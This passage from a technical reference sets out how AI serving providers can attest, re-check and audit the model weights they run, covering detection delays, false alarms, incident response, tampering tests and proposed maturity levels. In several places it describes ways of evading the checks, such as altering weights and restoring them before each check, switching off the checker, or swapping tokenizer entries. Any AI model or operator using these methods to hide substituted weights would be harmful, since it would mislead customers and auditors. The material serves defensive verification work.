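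If these receipts were combined with Modelwrap, the attestation would cover the signing key, the root of the approved weights and the code that enforces the root. A signed answer would then come from a server that could read only approved weights from its protected disk. The customer would have to require some of the receipt's optional fields, because on Intel TDX the mandatory measurements cover the platform but not the serving program. The receipts would still leave out the GPU's attestation, and the combination would not measure the copy of the weights in GPU memory.

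Other drafts cover smaller parts of the problem. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) defines fields for reporting the integrity of a model's parameters, and Krishnan (2026) lists model substitution and weight tampering as threats. The IETF's attestation working group has adopted a more general draft on "measured components", according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. That draft describes how to report digests of items such as firmware, loaded software or stored files. A digest of weights could use the same format, but a standard for serving would still have to define which weights to measure and when.

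### The attacker

A provider's claim to protect its weights means little unless the provider specifies the attacker. An ordinary program on the server can detect memory faults and Rowhammer bit flips caused by another customer. An intruder with administrator rights could fake that program's results, so protection against intruders requires a trusted execution environment (TEE). A serving company that owns the machines could break the TEE, so its customers need evidence from outside the server, such as replay checks.

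A standard could let each provider choose from a short list of attackers to defend against and publish its choice. This would be more practical than requiring every provider to defend against its own staff, which would be simple for customers to understand but which few providers could do today. The provider should also have to state whether its claim covers physical attacks, since Intel and AMD exclude them. Tsyrulnikov lists four assumptions behind a receipt, including correct hardware and an honest signing program, and warns that the guarantees fail if any of them is false. A standard could require providers to state their own assumptions in the same way.

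### What to measure

Changing other files can alter a model's answers even if the weights stay the same. If someone swapped the entries for "safe" and "unsafe" in the tokenizer's vocabulary, each word would appear in the output where the other should. An OMS signature can already cover these files, but adapters need measuring too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes how developers assemble AI systems from pre-trained models, adapters, datasets and software packages published by others.

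Separate digests for the base weights, each adapter and the configuration seem worth the extra records, especially for a provider with thousands of adapters, because an alarm would show which part had changed. A single digest for the whole set would be the simplest to compare, but changing a default setting would look the same as replacing the model. With separate digests, each signed answer could list the digest of the adapter that the server used.

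Flores recommends that providers name an exact version rather than an alias that they can later point to different weights. If one name covered five versions, the customer would know only that one of the five had answered.

### A reference digest for each layout

Sharif has the developer hash the weights in "canonical order" but doesn't define that order. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a digest of the files doesn't describe the form that the weights take in memory. A standard would have to define the order and then choose how to compare the files with memory:

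| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Put the weights back in the publisher's order before hashing | One reference covers every reversible layout | Uses extra time and memory, and can't undo quantisation |
| Compute a reference for each layout | Works with ordinary hash functions | Someone has to prepare new references for each layout |
| Add up the digests of the blocks | One reference covers several layouts | Fails if the software breaks up the blocks or changes precision |

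Computing a reference for each layout is probably the best starting point, because the checker can then hash the memory as is. Whoever prepares the references would sign a layout record that lists the original digest, the serving software, its settings and the digest expected on each GPU. If 1,000 servers split the model over four GPUs in the same way, they need only four reference digests in total. The record should contain enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the digests.

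### Who measures and who verifies

The measuring program has to run on the provider's machines, but someone other than the provider should supply the reference digests and judge the results so that customers can rely on them.

Customers could verify each server themselves, or an auditor could do it once on behalf of many customers. An auditor is more realistic for most customers, but a bank or a government department might want to verify the servers directly.

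A standard should require whoever verifies a server to report what they checked. Tsyrulnikov requires verification software to state whether it checked only the receipt or also the attestation behind it. This distinction already matters because Tsyrulnikov's own test program performs the full check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It treats Intel TDX receipts as having passed only the weaker, receipt-only check.

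The evidence must also cover every server that can answer a request. A provider could run 900 verified servers and 100 unverified ones behind the same web address. If each verified server signed its answers with its own attested key, customers could notice any answers without a valid signature.

Customers should supply the random number that goes into each signed answer. In Sharif's draft the server chooses it, but Tsyrulnikov points out that a number chosen by the server gives no protection against replayed answers.

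### How long a change may go undetected

A standard could specify how often to check the weights, or it could limit the delay between a change and the alarm. Limiting the delay would be more useful to customers and would let the operator choose the method.

Suppose 1,000 servers share ten million requests a day equally, so each answers about seven a minute. If someone alters the weights on one server and leaves them altered, these are the worst cases:

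| Method | Longest delay | Answers from altered weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full check every minute | 1 minute | 7 |
| A different 1% every minute, in a fixed order | 100 minutes | 700 |
| The same, with the order reshuffled after each round | Almost 200 minutes | 1,400 |
| Full check every day | 1 day | 10,000 |
| Full check every 30 days | 30 days | 300,000 |

Reshuffling the reading order each round doubles the longest delay because the checker might read a block first in one round and last in the next. A checker that picks a fresh random sample each time has no longest delay, only a probability of finding the change by a certain time, so it couldn't meet a fixed limit.

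The limit has to apply to missing reports as well. If a checker stops reporting, the operator should treat the server as altered once the permitted delay has passed. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid an alarm by switching the checker off.

A standard should also require providers to disclose that no such limit covers an attacker who restores the approved weights before every check.

An hour might be a reasonable first limit. A committee could shorten it once somebody had measured GPU hashing on busy servers.

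### False alarms and updates on 1,000 servers

Suppose an operator runs the 140 GB model on 1,000 servers and tests each server's answers once a day with a statistical method such as DiFR. If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of unaltered servers, the operator will get an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If someone alters one server a year and the test detects it, only one alarm in 366 will be genuine. The staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the year ended.

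The operator can repeat the test with new answers before alerting anyone. If the errors are independent, both tests will give a false alarm only about once every 1,000 days. But a server with an unusual GPU might fail both tests for the same harmless reason.

Comparing exact digests produces no false alarms if the references are correct and the memory holds the approved bytes. An operator who checked every server once a minute would make 1.44 million comparisons a day, so a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,440 false alarms a day. Output tests are still useful for detecting a server that answers with weights the checker never reads.

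With exact digests, most false alarms would come from poor records. If the operator installed serving software that arranged the weights differently and forgot to add the new references, all 1,000 servers would raise an alarm at the first check.

Updates therefore need a record for each server. Suppose the operator replaces version A with version B on 50 servers at a time, and each group takes 15 minutes. The whole update takes five hours. For the first group, the record might look like this:

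| Time | State of the first 50 servers | Version the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 09:00 | Serving A | A |
| 09:00 | Out of service and loading B | Neither, and the servers receive no requests |
| 09:10 | Loaded, with the first full check under way | B |
| 09:15 | Serving B | B |
| 14:00 | Serving B, like all the other servers | B |

Accepting either version on any server until 14:00 would be simpler, but it would let an attacker put version A back on an updated server without triggering an alarm. This would be especially harmful if the operator was replacing A because of a security flaw.

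Signing keys have to change with the weights. Sharif recommends keeping a replaced key in the public list for 30 days so that customers can verify recent answers. During that time, anyone who still had the old key could sign new answers from version A. Publishing when each key was retired would let customers who check answers as they arrive reject those signatures.

The log of approved changes should record who approved each change and the digests before and after it. It should be kept on a separate machine, in a form that nobody can edit later, because an intruder who could add entries could approve their own change. Requiring a second person's signature would make that harder, though it would also slow down urgent fixes. Sharif's chain has records for quantisation but would need to add them for adapters. It lets a provider revoke a stolen signing key, but it would also need a way to withdraw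 a faulty version of a model.

### Evidence about closed weights

A company can publish a root without publishing the model, as Modelwrap allows, but the root still reveals when the company changes the weights and whether two services use the same ones. A thief could also use it to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine.

Some formats disclose more than necessary. Sharif's weight record includes the architecture, the number of layers and the number of parameters, which developers of closed models often keep secret. A separate digest for each layer would also show which layers an update had changed.

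The company could hide the root by hashing it together with a secret random number and publishing only the result. Customers could still check that the published value stayed the same. An auditor who knew the secret number could confirm which weights the value referred to, but a thief without the number couldn't use the value to authenticate a copy. The disadvantage is that nobody else could compare the value with a known model. Tsyrulnikov suggests similar protection for digests of requests and answers, because anyone could otherwise hash "yes" and "no" and see which result matches the digest of a hidden answer.

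An outside group that tested the model for safety could sign the digest of the version it tested. Customers would then know, without seeing the weights, that the server was supposed to use them.

### Responding to an alarm

An operator's first instinct may be to restart a server that fails a check, but restarting would destroy the evidence. A standard should require the operator to act in this order:

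1. Stop sending requests to the server, but leave it running.
2. Copy the altered weights, the memory-error log and the record of approved changes to another machine.
3. Reload the model from verified files, or rebuild the server if an intruder may have had access.
4. Tell the affected customers.

Copying all 140 GB to a drive that writes 1.4 GB per second would take 100 seconds. With a Merkle tree, the operator could copy only the blocks that don't match. If the GPU is in confidential mode, the operator can't read its memory from outside, so the checking program must be able to export an encrypted copy.

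The pattern of mismatches can suggest what to look at first:

| Finding | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One altered block on one server | A memory fault or a Rowhammer flip | The error log and the other programs that used the GPU |
| Many altered blocks on one server | A failed update or an intruder | The update record and recent administrator logins |
| The same mismatch on every updated server | A missing or incorrect reference | The layout record and the signed files |
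| No report from the checker | A crash, or someone switched the checker off | The server's logs, from a separate machine |

Removing altered servers automatically limits the harm, but if someone forgot to add a reference, the system could shut down all 1,000 servers within a minute. An attacker might also trigger false alarms to cause such a shutdown. The operator could let the system remove up to 50 servers and have a person decide about any more. But if an attacker had altered the whole fleet, customers would keep receiving bad answers while that person decided. Some customers would prefer an outage, so the contract should specify which approach the operator will take.

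If an intruder might have copied the server's signing key, the operator also has to revoke it. Under Sharif's draft, customers must then reject answers signed with that key.

The operator should notify everyone who received an answer between the last successful check and the moment the server stopped taking requests. An altered server would give about seven answers in that time with a full check every minute, and could give 10,000 with a daily check. Signed answers would help, because each one shows which deployment produced it and when.

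### Tests with deliberately altered weights

Tsyrulnikov's draft comes with 19 test files, two with valid receipts and 17 with invalid ones that have faults such as a wrong key, an old timestamp or an unexpected model digest. These files work well for testing software that reads receipts. They can't test whether the digest in a receipt matches the weights a server is running, because a server with altered weights could put the approved digest in a valid receipt.

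Format tests are still necessary. In Sharif's draft, the customer has to rebuild the signed record from the answer and its HTTP headers, but the headers don't include the model version or the deployment's identifier. The draft also doesn't specify the order or spacing of the fields. Two programs could both follow the draft and fail to verify each other's signatures.

For the weights themselves, an independent tester should make changes like these on a server that has no customers:

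- flip one bit in GPU memory, at a random position
- replace the model with a four-bit version, but leave the approved files on disk
- load an unapproved adapter through a web request
- change the tokenizer but not the weights
- alter one block and restore it before the next check
- switch off the checker
- install an approved update, which should not cause an alarm

The tester should measure the time from each change to the alarm and compare it with the provider's declared limit. Changing a block of weights and restoring it between checks will defeat most current systems. The published result should include that failure so that customers know about it.

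One successful test is weak evidence that a checker works reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of single-bit changes, a tester would need 299 trials without a miss, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. Showing with the same confidence that a statistical test has a false-alarm rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs on unchanged weights without an alarm. A tester could automate both sets of trials on a spare server.

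A provider could prepare a special machine for the test. To prevent this, the tester should choose a server from the live fleet without notice, take it out of service, and alter its weights before the provider can change anything else.

### Four possible levels

No widely used scheme grades how well a provider protects its weights while serving. CoSAI's three maturity levels all concern signing, from a signature on the model to signed claims about its development that software can check automatically. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft from Google, grades how far outsiders can inspect a system. Its five levels run from a publicly available program to a formal proof of the program's security properties.

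The four levels in this table are this reference's own synthesis. Each includes the ones above it.

| Level | What the provider does | Test it has to pass | Possible with today's products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Verifies a trusted signature on all weights, adapters and configuration files before loading | Refuses a file with one altered byte | Yes |
| Load-bound | Attests the approved root and the code that checks every read | Refuses weights altered on disk after start-up | Yes, but not against physical attacks |
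| Re-checked | Compares the weights in GPU memory with references, within a declared delay | Raises an alarm after a one-bit change in memory | Only with custom software |
| Externally verified | Lets an independent party test which weights produce its answers | Exposes a server that signs the approved digest but uses other weights | Partly |

An operator can reach the signed level with OMS. If the publisher hasn't signed a model, the operator can sign its own trusted copy, but that signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the operator signed them.

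Tinfoil already offers most of what the load-bound level requires, including for private weights. The provider would also have to block adapters that arrive over the network.

No finished product provides the re-checked level. The research prototypes for GPU hashing show that an operator could build one, but the operator would have to prepare the references and connect the checker to its update system. SILK would provide stronger protection, but it needs new chips.

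Customers can already do some external verification of open-weight models by replaying answers at temperature zero. A stronger check would let an auditor choose which ordinary requests to replay after the server had answered them, but it would still provide only statistical evidence from a sample. Exact evidence for every answer would require GPUs that can attest to the weights they use, or much faster zero-knowledge proofs.

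Laurie and colleagues give a whole system the level of its weakest part. Under this rule, one server at the signed level would lower a system with 999 re-checked servers to the signed level. One reason to apply such a strict rule is that customers usually can't choose which server answers them. CoSAI expects companies at different maturity levels to work together, with software falling back to weaker checks where necessary. A provider whose software did so would have to tell its customers, or they would believe they were getting the higher level.

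A single scale doesn't suit every operator. A company that worries only about Rowhammer and faulty memory might re-check its weights every minute without using a TEE. It would rank only as "signed", even though it could detect changes in GPU memory that a load-bound server would miss. It could publish both its level and how often it checks the memory.
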